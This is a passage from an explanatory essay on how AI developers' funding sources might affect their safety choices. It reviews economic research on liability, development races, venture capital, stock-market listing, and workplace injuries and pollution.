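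*The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the legal economist Steven Shavell (1986), gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. Such a person takes too little care, and may also take up activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the damage.

Suppose an accident with Larch's model would do $20 billion of damage, and $30 million of further testing would reduce the chance of it from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would prevent $100 million of damage on average, so it is clearly worth doing. But if Larch owns only $500 million, it can lose no more than that, so the testing saves it only $2.5 million on average. If Larch had to pay for any accident it caused, the testing would be worth its cost to the company only once it owned more than $6 billion.

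The problem is smaller if the law makes Larch pay only when it has been careless. Testing then removes its liability instead of just making an accident less likely, and the threshold in this example falls to $3 billion. This works only if a court can decide how much testing was enough, which is difficult with a new technology.

Small self-funded firms may be particularly exposed to this problem because they can build up assets only from profits and their founders' money. Selling shares adds cash that victims could claim, so a well-funded developer has more to lose in court. But a start-up that has already spent its venture money is no less exposed than a self-funded one. Shavell noted that a bad drug or a toxic release could use up the assets of even large companies, and the worst accidents people fear from AI would be larger still.

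A founder's fear of ruin might offset some of this. If everything she owns is in Larch, a 1% chance that the company fails may worry her far more than it would worry a fund with stakes in nineteen others. But her fear doesn't grow with the damage, because she loses everything whether the accident costs strangers $1 billion or $100 billion.

Compulsory insurance could improve safety if insurers can check how carefully a firm works. If they can't, it may reduce safety, because the insurer pays for accidents and the firm loses less. Another option is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such rules may shut out some firms with few assets. In AI, these rules would probably push self-funded developers to take the outside money they had avoided.

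### Racing against other developers

Fear of losing to a competitor can also make a firm careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams competing to make the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus s, builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

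Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means skill matters a lot compared with skimping on safety.

A team that lowers s slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. Against that, it faces a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n if there are n equal teams. When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the two effects balance at:

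s = μ / (e × n)

If s is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. With two teams and both μ and enmity (e) equal to 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is zero. In the first two-team case, the chance of disaster rises to 67% if each team can see how capable the other is.

The teams have no owners, customers or budgets, so funding can matter only by changing the formula's inputs. Plentiful venture capital may let more teams enter the race. A firm with a steady income from a modest product may not much mind losing, which would lower its enmity. An investor who owns shares in two developers may not mind which one wins, but a founder who owns only one probably will.

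Lack of money could also make a team more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues found that weaker teams choose less safety when each team knows only its own capability. A self-funded developer that can't afford as much computing power may well be a weaker team.

A self-funded owner's patience could help here, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two firms keep adjusting their speed, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The more they value future profits, the easier it is for both to hold back. But development costs nothing in this model, so it doesn't show whether a patient firm could afford to slow down.

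Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities until release. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more is dangerous applies to a different situation, in which teams choose their level of safety once and a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival speeds up, provided they notice in time. If AI development is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, the privacy of a self-funded firm is a disadvantage.

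*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives weak evidence about firms that fall behind. The experiment paired participants in a race where a safe move advanced them 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference.

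The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players made more unsafe moves when they were behind. That result depended on the details of the statistical analysis, while the tendency to follow an opponent's unsafe move was much more consistent. The players were also individuals making choices in a game, which is very different from a company deciding whether to release a model.

One careful firm can't do much to slow the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers, who take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months. Gan chose the inputs as an illustration, so the exact figures don't mean much. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals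 slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

### Paying for a frontier model

A self-funded firm may not be able to stay among the leading developers. OpenAI's revenue covered about 38% of its costs in 2025, so a company with the same sales and no outside money would have had to spend far less, even if its owners had taken no profit.

Catching up from a small start is harder still. If a leading model costs $5 billion to train and Larch makes a profit of $100 million a year, Larch could afford the model after six years of doubling its profit annually. But if the cost of a leading model also doubles every year, Larch's annual profit stays at 2% of that cost.

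Anthropic's sales covered its running costs for one quarter, but only after investors had put in a great deal of money. A product can fund frontier research if it is already enormous, as Google's advertising business is. A rich founder can also fund the research for a time, as DeepSeek's did.

Keeping self-funded firms away from the frontier isn't obviously bad for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brought AGI closer, but whether it made a disaster more or less likely depended on the size of the market.

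The cost of building frontier models also makes safety records harder to compare. If self-funded firms mostly make image generators or build on other companies' models, they may have fewer serious incidents simply because their products can do less. This selection effect would make their records weak evidence of how they would behave with a more dangerous model.

### When customer funding should help

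Living on sales should help most with faults that hurt paying customers quickly and visibly. If Larch's program leaked a law firm's files, the law firm would soon know that Larch was to blame. A founder with good profit margins and no plan to sell the company would have strong reasons to delay the release until her engineers had fixed the fault. A venture fund in its ninth year might prefer to risk releasing the program without the fix.

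How a company is funded should make little difference when its product's faults harm people who aren't its customers. If Larch's program helps criminals write convincing fake contracts, its customers have no reason to cancel. Any owner who looks only at profit will release the program unless a court or regulator makes the harm expensive for Larch.

Relying on customers for funding is likely to hurt safety when money is short. A founder with enough cash for two months of wages can't afford a three-month delay, however patient she is, while a competitor with $10 billion from investors can. Her company also has to use the same computer chips to serve customers and test new models. If sales fall, she may move chips from testing to serving customers to keep the company in business.

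## What studies of venture-backed and listed companies find

Economists have studied thousands of companies in other industries to see how venture capital and stock market listings change them, mostly by measuring speed, growth, profit, spending and patents. Venture-backed firms tend to reach the market sooner and grow larger than other young firms. Much of the evidence on listed companies suggests that they cut back on long-term work, which isn't the same as growing too fast, so it fits the worry about AI less well.

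### Speed and size

Hellmann and Puri (2000), in *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, tested whether venture capital gets products to customers sooner, using a hand-collected database of more than 170 high-tech start-ups in Silicon Valley. The researchers who built it didn't select firms by funding source, so it also included firms funded by wealthy individuals or corporations.

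Hellmann and Puri (2002) compared the date of each firm's first venture money with the date of its first sale. In *Venture Capital and the Internet Bubble*, they reported that the arrival of a venture investor raised the probability of bringing a product to market by 79%. Suppose Larch has a 2% chance each month of making its first sale. A venture investor would raise that to about 3.6%, and if the monthly chance never changed, the average wait would fall from 50 months to 28.

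Venture funds may be good at finding firms that are about to start selling. Hellmann and Puri ran further tests and rejected this selection effect as the full explanation for their result. It could still explain part of the result, because funding was not randomly assigned.

The effect was stronger among firms with a new kind of product than among those entering an established market. These innovators took longer than other firms to make a first sale and were more likely to have venture capital. AI developers resemble the innovators, so this result is the closest we have to direct evidence that venture money speeds up firms like them. But a firm can reach the market sooner by hiring engineers earlier or by testing less, and we can't tell which it did from the date of its first sale.

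Firms with venture capital were also much more likely to bring in a chief executive from outside. When an outsider took over, the founder stayed on in another role about 40% of the time, whether or not the firm had venture capital. A founder who wants to delay a product for safety reasons may therefore lose the power to do so without leaving the company, although the outsider could just as well be the more careful of the two.

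Puri and Zarutskie (2012), in *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms*, followed firms over 25 years and matched each venture-backed firm with similar firms that had no venture capital. The venture-backed firms grew larger, whether they succeeded or failed, but they were no more profitable by the time they listed, found a buyer or closed. This is consistent with their investors caring more about growth than early profit.

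The venture-backed firms also failed less often, mainly because fewer of them closed in the first years after getting the money. Puri and Zarutskie checked whether funds were passing off failures as acquisitions and found that this didn't explain the difference. The result seems to conflict with the idea that funds willingly let most of their companies fail in pursuit of one huge success. Both could be true, since a fund may keep a company open for several years while pushing it toward a risky plan. But venture money evidently gives some firms more time, even though it also comes with deadlines.

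Newer work confirms the difference in size. Ando (2025), in *Dynamics of High-Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists*, used US Census records and found that jobs and wages grew much faster at venture-backed firms than at firms with other funding. The venture-backed firms also needed large investments at the start. Ando then built a model in which start-ups choose between venture funds, wealthy individuals and banks. In the working-paper version, investors' advice on management accounted for about 22% of the growth of venture-backed firms. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that investors affect growth through their advice as well as their money.

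ITIF's *Venture Capital and Advanced Technologies Drive US Employment* (2025) reports that firms that have venture backing and also use advanced technology make up 0.07% of American firms but provide 8.6% of jobs. ITIF described the second share as more than 12,000 times the first, but it is a little over 120 times, because ITIF's index counts equal shares as 100. Even the correct raw figure doesn't show venture capital's effect on employment, since funds look for firms that are likely to become large.

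### Hurried funds and attentive ones

A venture firm may want a company to list for reasons that have little to do with the company. The economist Paul Gompers described one such reason, which he called "grandstanding", in *Grandstanding in the Venture Capital Industry* (1996). A new venture firm has no track record, so it needs a visible success before it asks investors for its next fund. Taking a company public provides that success, even if the company would have benefited from staying private for another year or two.

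Gompers examined 433 listings of venture-backed companies. Companies backed by young venture firms were nearly two years younger when they listed than those backed by established firms, and the young firms had spent 14 months less on their boards. These companies' shares also tended to sell too cheaply, so the existing owners gave up money to list. The young firms timed the listings to coincide with raising their next fund.

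Young venture firms may also back different kinds of companies than established firms do, so some of the gap could be another selection effect, though that would not easily explain the timing. The finding probably matters more for small AI start-ups than for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose largest backers include technology companies that don't need to take a company public to prove themselves.

Attention from investors can help too. Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend tested this in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016) by studying new airline routes that shortened the journey between venture investors and companies they already partly owned, which made visits easier. An airline has no reason to open a route for the sake of one start-up, so the change is close to random for the company.

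After such a route opened, the companies produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations from later ones. The companies also became slightly more likely to go public or be acquired. Because a new route might also bring other business to a city, the authors compared companies in the same place whose investors lived in different places, which separated the effect of investor visits from that of a local boom.

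These effects are modest and concern useful inventions, not risks. Still, they are some evidence that investors do not always hinder careful work. An investor who visits every month is also better placed to notice that a company has dropped its tests, if she asks about them.

That depends on investors having the time and knowledge to ask. The firms Hellmann and Puri studied all dated from before the internet boom of the late 1990s. They suspected, without data to test it, that the boom made venture capital worse at guiding companies. Experienced funds raised far more than before, and newcomers competed for deals by paying higher prices. Hellmann and Puri thought many of these newcomers understood finance better than they understood running a technology firm. If they were right, estimates from calmer years may overstate how much useful supervision AI companies got from the investors who rushed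 to fund them.

### Firms that listed and firms that nearly did

Comparing companies before and after a listing can mislead, because many list when they are doing unusually well, perhaps just after a breakthrough, and would probably have done worse afterwards even if they had stayed private. Private firms are also a poor comparison, because most never planned to list.

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that filed to go public in the United States and completed the listing with those that filed but withdrew and stayed private. The sample included nearly 2,000 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). All of them had wanted to list, so they were at a similar stage.

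Even so, a company might withdraw its filing because its research was going badly. Bernstein therefore looked for a cause of withdrawals unrelated to the companies' research, and used movements in the NASDAQ, an American stock exchange with many technology companies. After filing, a company spends some weeks presenting itself to investors and finding out what they would pay. If share prices in general fall during those weeks, more companies withdraw. This is a natural experiment, in which an outside event sorts companies into groups roughly as a coin toss would.

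Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 companies file to go public in the same year, and half happen to file just before the market falls. Of the 100 lucky companies, 90 list, compared with only 70 of the 100 unlucky ones. Bernstein measured a patent's novelty by how often later patents cited it relative to other patents from the same year and field, so a score of 1 is average. Say the lucky group's patents score 0.92 over the next five years and the unlucky group's score 1.

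The two groups were alike when they filed, apart from their luck, so the 0.08 gap should come from the 20 additional companies that listed in the lucky group. Those 20 are a fifth of their group, so listing must have lowered their scores by 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4 to lower the whole group's average by 0.08. The calculation does not compare companies that chose to list with companies that chose not to.

The method would fail if a fall in the market affected later research other than through the decision to list, for example if it was an early sign of bad years for a whole technology. Bernstein therefore compared companies that filed in the same year and judged their patents against others in the same field, so a bad spell for everyone should cancel out. He also checked market movements outside the weeks when they could change whether a company listed, and found that they had no effect on its later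 patents.

With this method, Bernstein found that going public reduced the novelty of companies' patents by about 40%, but the number of patents didn't change. An earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), also titled *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, put the decline at 50%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Important inventors became more likely to leave after their company went public, and those who stayed produced less novel work than before. Newly listed companies also had more spin-offs, which suggests that some of those who left started their own firms. New hires made up for only part of the loss.

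The listed companies also gained patents by acquiring other companies. In the five years after listing, these patents made up almost a third of their total and were better than the ones they produced themselves. So the companies stayed interested in new technology after listing, but got more of it through acquisitions.

Bernstein considered several explanations. Managers of a listed company may avoid unusual projects because they could lose their jobs if one failed. Private companies might have been pursuing too many unusual projects. Or money from the listing may have let companies concentrate on selling what they had already invented, which companies that stayed private couldn't afford to do. Only the first explanation involves harmful pressure from the stock market.

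One test in the 2011 draft supports this explanation. Some chief executives also chair the board that is supposed to supervise them, which makes them harder to remove. At their companies, novelty fell less after listing and inventors were less likely to leave. Bernstein couldn't rule out that inventors themselves lost some motivation once they owned a smaller share of the company and could cash out.

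These two explanations lead to different predictions for Anthropic. Its founders control a majority of votes on most matters, so if job security explains the effect, going public should affect its research less than it did at the average company in the study. If the effect comes from staff being able to sell their shares, founder control won't help much, and Anthropic's employees had far more to sell than most inventors do.

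Vikas Aggarwal and David Hsu found a similar result for biotechnology start-ups but explained it differently. They found that private start-ups innovated the most, those bought by another company innovated less, and those that had listed innovated the least. They attributed this order mainly to how much public scrutiny each kind of firm faces, rather than to the departure of important people, as Knowledge at Wharton reported. If scrutiny is the cause, the disclosures that help outsiders judge a company's risks may also make its managers more cautious about which projects they start.

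### The same test in Europe

Larrain, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Performance and Commercialization Strategy*, applied Bernstein's approach to 3,467 attempted listings in 16 European countries between 1997 and 2017. Companies completed 3,037 of these and withdrew 430. The researchers used market returns over the 30 days before the decision to list or withdraw. Unlike earlier researchers, they had financial accounts for the companies that withdrew.

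Larrain and colleagues used stock market movements to isolate the effect of listing and found that it raised profitability. Earlier studies had found that profits usually fall after a listing, which some economists took as a sign that stock markets make companies worse. But Larrain and colleagues found the same fall in companies that had withdrawn their plans to list and stayed private.

The increase was close to one standard deviation, or roughly 24 percentage points of yearly return on assets, which would take a typical company in the sample from 3% to around 27%. The authors called the effect large but plausible. An ordinary company seems unlikely to improve that much within two years, although the estimate applies only to companies that a bad month in the market could have deterred from listing. A more cautious reading is that listing probably didn't reduce profits.

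Listed companies also set up more subsidiaries, entered more countries and replaced executives more often. Their assets and sales seem to have grown as well, but those estimates were too imprecise to rely on. The companies patented less, however. Larrain and colleagues concluded that going public shifts companies from exploring new ideas to making money from the ones they have.

They gave Uber as an illustration, though it wasn't in their sample. Uber sold its self-driving car unit in 2020, after going public, as its chief executive tried to keep a promise to make the company profitable. A listed AI developer might likewise drop an expensive project with no customers. The financial reasons would be the same whether the project was a long-term safety programme or a dangerous line of research.

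The European study only partly replicates the American one. Larrain and colleagues described their result on patents as in line with Bernstein's, but they found that the number of patents fell after a listing, whereas he found that the number didn't change and the patents became less novel. Both results suggest that companies do less ambitious research after listing, but they differ too much for anyone to predict what a particular company will stop doing.

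The results on profit also weaken the claim that public shareholders always want growth first. Companies in the European sample grew and became more profitable at the same time, and Larrain and colleagues thought that listed firms focused their growth on businesses with good margins. This pattern fits the investors Clayton Christensen recommended, who are impatient for profit, better than the ones he warned about.

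### Whether listed firms invest less

Other economists have compared listed companies directly with private ones that never tried to list, and they have come to opposite conclusions.

John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed American firms with private firms of similar size in the same industries in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015). The listed firms invested substantially less and were slower to increase investment when their opportunities improved. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts.

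Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard found the reverse in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (2016). They had data on 74,670 projects in the US natural gas industry, so they could compare how firms responded to the same change in the market. Private firms responded less than listed ones. Private firms adjusted their drilling when wells were cheap, but when new opportunities required a lot of capital, they didn't drill more and often sold the projects to listed firms. Larrain and colleagues noted that Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios came to a similar conclusion about makers of medical devices in 2017.

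Part of the disagreement is about method. Asker and his colleagues matched firms on size and industry, but private firms may differ in ways that don't appear in their accounts, such as having an unusually ambitious owner. Comparing firms within one industry removes some of those differences, but results from natural gas may not apply to other industries. Larrain and colleagues thought that selection effects make most comparisons between private and listed firms less clear.

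The effect of going public probably also depends partly on how much outside money a firm needs. Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu divided industries by this need in *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017). They found that listed companies spent more on research and had better patents than private ones in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, but had no such advantage in industries where firms can mostly fund themselves. On this account, a listing brings both money and pressure, and the money matters more to firms that couldn't otherwise get it.

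Say Larch wants to build a $200 million data centre and earns $20 million a year. If it is private and can't find investors, it won't build the centre, however patient its owner is. If it is listed, it may sell shares and build it, even though its managers worry about quarterly results. A competitor that needs only $5 million for its next project gains much less from a listing but faces the same pressure over quarterly results.

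Advanced AI depends on outside money more than almost any other industry, so a listing could help developers invest more if they lacked easy access to capital. Private firms in these studies usually lacked that access, but OpenAI has it. The difference that Gilje and Taillard observed between listed and private gas companies may therefore hardly exist among the leading AI developers. It is more likely to appear between those developers and a self-funded firm.

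Economists generally treat a quick response to new opportunities as a sign of a healthy firm, but in AI the opportunity might be a chance to train a more powerful model before anyone knows how to test it. If Asker and his co-authors are right, private developers would take that chance faster than listed ones. Their study supports the claim that stock markets make managers short-sighted, but it also suggests that a listing could slow AI development.

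### Shares about to vest and targets to meet

In Stein's model, managers care about the current share price for reasons such as a planned sale of their own shares. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen tested this in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017). Companies often pay chief executives in shares that they can sell only after several years, when the shares "vest". Boards set the vesting dates years in advance, so a chief executive can't easily pick them to suit the company's current projects.

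When more of a chief executive's shares were about to vest, growth in the company's spending on research and equipment was lower. The company was also more likely to match or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, as one would expect if managers were trimming costs to reach them. Cutting waste seems unlikely to explain the timing, since there is no obvious reason waste would become easier to find just as the chief executive gained the right to sell shares, though some of the spending cut may have been wasteful.

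This study is closer to the AI case than most other evidence because it separates the effect of selling shares soon from the effect of being listed. Every company in it was listed, yet behaviour still varied with how soon shares could be sold. Outsiders could look for the same effect at Anthropic and SpaceX by comparing the dates on which insiders may sell shares with the dates of model releases, or with how long each model spent in testing. With only a few releases a year, a pattern could easily be chance, but a run of hurried releases shortly before resale dates would be a reason to ask questions.

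Executives have also described such trade-offs. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). They asked what a company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said it might delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Separately, 78% said they would give up some long-term value to have smoother earnings.

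The answers concern hypothetical situations, and people may overstate or understate what they would do. But respondents had little reason to make themselves look short-sighted, so the high figures are still informative. Maintenance is the item most like safety work, because cutting it saves money now, while a breakdown may come years later or never.

Some AI developers have no earnings target, and many of their investors care more about revenue growth. In the last weeks of a quarter, a manager might cancel a contract with outside testers to meet an earnings target, or release a new model before the quarter ends to meet a revenue target. Either could mean less testing, but a researcher who looked only for spending cuts would miss the early release.

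### What carries over to AI developers

These studies counted patents, sales, wells and dollars. None measured safety, such as how long a firm tested its products or whether anyone got hurt. To apply the results to AI, readers have to decide which of the four things counted safety work resembles, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

Bernstein found a 40% decline in the novelty of patents at companies that went public. The unusual projects these companies gave up closely resemble both research into how AI systems reason, with no product planned, and research into entirely new and more powerful kinds of AI. If a listing discouraged both, a developer might understand its models less well but also increase their power more slowly. The study doesn't show which effect would matter more.

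His findings about people may apply more directly, since safety researchers who can sell their shares may leave, as inventors did. A company can replace some of the expertise it loses by buying a smaller firm, but it can't go back and add three months of testing before a model's release.

The companies in these studies were also very different from the leading AI developers. Half of those in the European sample had assets of less than about €11 million. The method that Bernstein and Larrain and colleagues used is most informative about companies that a bad month could put off listing, and a small company in that position has little in common with Anthropic.

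Bernstein followed companies for five years after they filed to go public, partly because research takes years to produce patents and patents take more years to collect citations. The same period for Anthropic would end in 2031.

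## What studies of injuries, pollution and accidents find

Some economists have measured harm directly in other industries by counting injuries, deaths, safety violations and tonnes of greenhouse gas. Their results partly support the worry about stock markets, because pressure to meet profit targets seems to make workplaces more dangerous. But a shortage of cash seems to as well, and a firm without outside investors may have few ways to raise more. Listed companies also get more attention from reporters and inspectors, which appears to reduce common injuries.

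### Coal mines that changed owners

The closest test of listing itself comes from American coal mines. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) studied 4,257 mines, some of which moved from private to listed ownership because a listed company bought them or their owner went public. They compared the same mines before and after the change, which removes lasting differences between mines, such as the type of coal. Government inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and grade each safety violation by how likely it is to cause an accident, so Gilje and Wittry could measure danger before anyone got hurt.

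After a mine moved to a listed owner, it had 57% more violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident. The number of more dangerous violations didn't clearly change. Miners also produced 13.2% more coal per hour, and violations rose mainly at the mines where productivity grew most. If wages and hours stayed the same, the extra coal would add about $3.2 million a year to the average mine's profit.

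Deaths rose as well. The average mine had 0.022 deaths a year, or one every 45 years, and having a listed owner added about 0.097 a year, or one every ten years. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, which is probably too large to apply to listed mines in general. If every listed mine in the sample had that many extra deaths, those deaths would make up nearly all of the roughly 470 in the data, even though private firms owned more than three quarters of the mines.

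The increases in violations and productivity came entirely from years when coal prices were falling. A private owner closely involved in the business knows that low prices caused a bad year. Shareholders in a listed company can't easily tell whether low prices or bad management caused it, so its managers have more reason to push for extra coal. This closely resembles Stein's account of why managers inflate results.

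Private owners may also care about their neighbours. Listing made a difference only at mines near the company's headquarters, where a private owner is more likely to know the miners. When the government moved inspection offices farther away, violations rose at listed mines but not at private ones.

The main weakness is that companies choose which mines to buy. A takeover can also change how a mine works for reasons unrelated to the buyer being listed. Gilje and Wittry checked that violations weren't already rising before the change, which helps with the first problem but not the second. They have also become more cautious. Their 2021 abstract described safety as deteriorating "dramatically", but they dropped that word from the 2022 version.

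### Fewer injuries at listed firms

*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite in a broader comparison of injuries at listed and private firms across many American industries. Listed firms had 7.9 injuries a year per 100 employees and private firms had 8.4, according to the paper's online appendix. Adjusting for industry, size and debt widened the gap to about one injury per 100 employees.

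They attributed the difference to closer scrutiny of listed firms. The media paid more attention to safety problems there, and regulators were more likely to make unscheduled inspections and imposed larger penalties. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed firms than at private ones, which is consistent with press coverage having made listed firms more careful. In an interview for Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours*, Liang added that listed firms are better funded, and that reporters and regulators don't have the resources to watch every company equally.

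Some of the gap could be a selection effect. When the researchers corrected for this statistically, the estimated gap grew to 5.7 injuries, compared with an average of 9.1 at private firms. An effect that large is hard to believe, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Listed firms also advertised more often for skilled workers, who might be more careful, but adjusting for that barely changed the result.

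The two studies conflict less than they seem to. After adjusting for differences between mines, Gilje and Wittry also found no clear gap in ordinary injuries. They did find a gap in deaths and in violations that were unlikely to cause an accident. Listed companies may work hard to prevent the injuries that inspectors and reporters regularly see, while accepting dangers that are more remote. That would be worrying for AI, since many of the accidents people fear most are also remote.

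### Meeting the forecast by a cent

A listed company's share price can fall sharply when its profit is only slightly below forecasts. eBay's shares fell by 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent per share below analysts' forecasts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A company that only just meets its forecast may have had to push hard to do so.

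Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts hurts workers. They used 35,350 yearly injury records from workplaces at 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reported that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at firms that met or narrowly beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at firms that met or narrowly beat their forecasts.

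Injuries at these firms rose with workloads and with cuts to discretionary spending, which may include training and supervision. The study doesn't prove that the forecast caused the heavier workloads or the cuts. A firm with unexpectedly strong orders might work its staff harder and so reach its forecast without any manager aiming for it. But firms that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries, which makes it less likely that busyness is the full explanation.

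The gap was smaller where injuries cost the company more. This was true in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised the cost of compensating workers, and at firms that depended on government contracts, because governments often refuse to hire firms with poor safety records. A listed AI developer that could lose a large government contract over a safety failure would have a similar reason to be careful in the last weeks of a quarter.

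Analysts can also encourage safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2022) found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. Managers may be tempted to skip training to meet an analyst's forecast, but analysts' questions about accidents make that riskier. Such questions work best when analysts can ask about a specific figure, such as the number of injuries last year.

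### Pollution and the type of private owner

Greenhouse gas emissions are a better comparison for harm to strangers than workplace injuries, because the polluter bears almost none of the damage. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) uses American government records from 2007 to 2016 to compare listed firms with private firms owned by private equity investors and with independent private firms.

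After adjusting for industry, state, size and debt, Shive and Forster found that independent private firms emitted about a third less than listed ones. Among the largest polluters, the gap was 72%. Environmental regulators also penalised independent private firms less often. But private firms with private equity investors rarely differed from listed firms. This suggests that whether a firm has financial investors may matter more than whether it is listed.

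But the independent firms in the sample are unusual. They made up only 8.4% of the firms with emissions data, and many were energy cooperatives, which are owned by their customers. That ownership may lead cooperatives to pollute less, and few AI developers are likely to become cooperatives. The result also depends on the adjustments, since without them listed firms emitted less per dollar of sales than independent private firms.

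Economic theory doesn't clearly predict that privately held companies will pollute less than listed ones. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* argues that small shareholders should want a company to spend more on avoiding pollution than large shareholders do. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, and a $1 million filter on the local factory would spare each of them $2,000 of harm. A resident who owns a thousandth of the factory would pay $1,000 for the filter through lower profits and gain $2,000. A resident who owns half of the factory would also gain $2,000 but would pay $500,000.

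By that argument, listed companies should pollute less, since they have many more small shareholders. Shive and Forster mostly found the reverse. One possible reason is that small shareholders rarely make the decisions. Another, taken from earlier theoretical work, is that people who own a tiny part of a company feel little responsibility for what it does. Among listed firms, though, those with more mutual fund ownership emitted less, so some outside shareholders may encourage companies to pollute less.

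### Private equity, injuries and deaths

Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and sell them some years later. A fund that buys a listed company normally takes it off the stock exchange. These purchases, called buyouts, let economists see what happens when a company leaves the stock market but still has demanding investors.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied buyouts between 1997 and 2007. It compared each workplace with up to five others that no private equity fund had bought, of similar size and in the same industry. Injuries fell by 11.1% to 15.0% after buyouts of listed companies. The drop began in the second year, which fits a gradual change in working practices.

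Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found serious violations 22% to 29% less often. This matters because companies record their own injuries, and a new owner might simply have reported fewer of them. The companies cut employment by about 13%, but the cuts were larger at the safer workplaces, so they did not seem to be getting rid of their most dangerous jobs.

Injuries didn't change after buyouts of companies that were already private, although this sample was small. The contrast with listed companies supports the idea that leaving the stock market helped. The decline was also larger at companies that many analysts had followed, or whose shareholders had traded often. This is hard to reconcile with Bradley and colleagues' finding that analysts make firms safer, unless the buyouts also freed those companies from greater short-term pressure.

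Cohn and colleagues interviewed executives to find out what had changed. Some described closer monitoring of daily operations. A former private equity executive said that funds sometimes expected profits to fall for two years while they made improvements, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". People in private equity have an interest in describing themselves this way. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues linked the decline to relief from short-term market pressure, but in the 2020 version they called any such conclusion speculative.

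Private equity had a much worse effect in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership raised patients' risk of death by 11%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would have died under another owner, about 111 would die under private equity. Homes owned by private equity also had fewer nurses and complied less with standards of care.

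Simple death rates would have hidden this, because the homes took in healthier patients after funds bought them. Gupta and colleagues accounted for that by using the distance between patients and homes. People tend to choose a nearby home, and how close they live to a fund-owned one has little to do with their health. The 11% therefore applies to patients whose choice depended on distance, and others may have fared differently.

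A factory loses money through lost working days and fines when a worker is injured, so an owner willing to wait for returns may profit from preventing injuries. A nursing home may lose very little when care gets worse, because patients find it hard to judge and the government pays much of the bill. Similar investors could therefore improve safety in factories and worsen it in nursing homes. This suggests that investors' effect on safety at an AI developer depends heavily on whether the developer loses money when its model does harm.

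### Nuclear reactors that earn only while running

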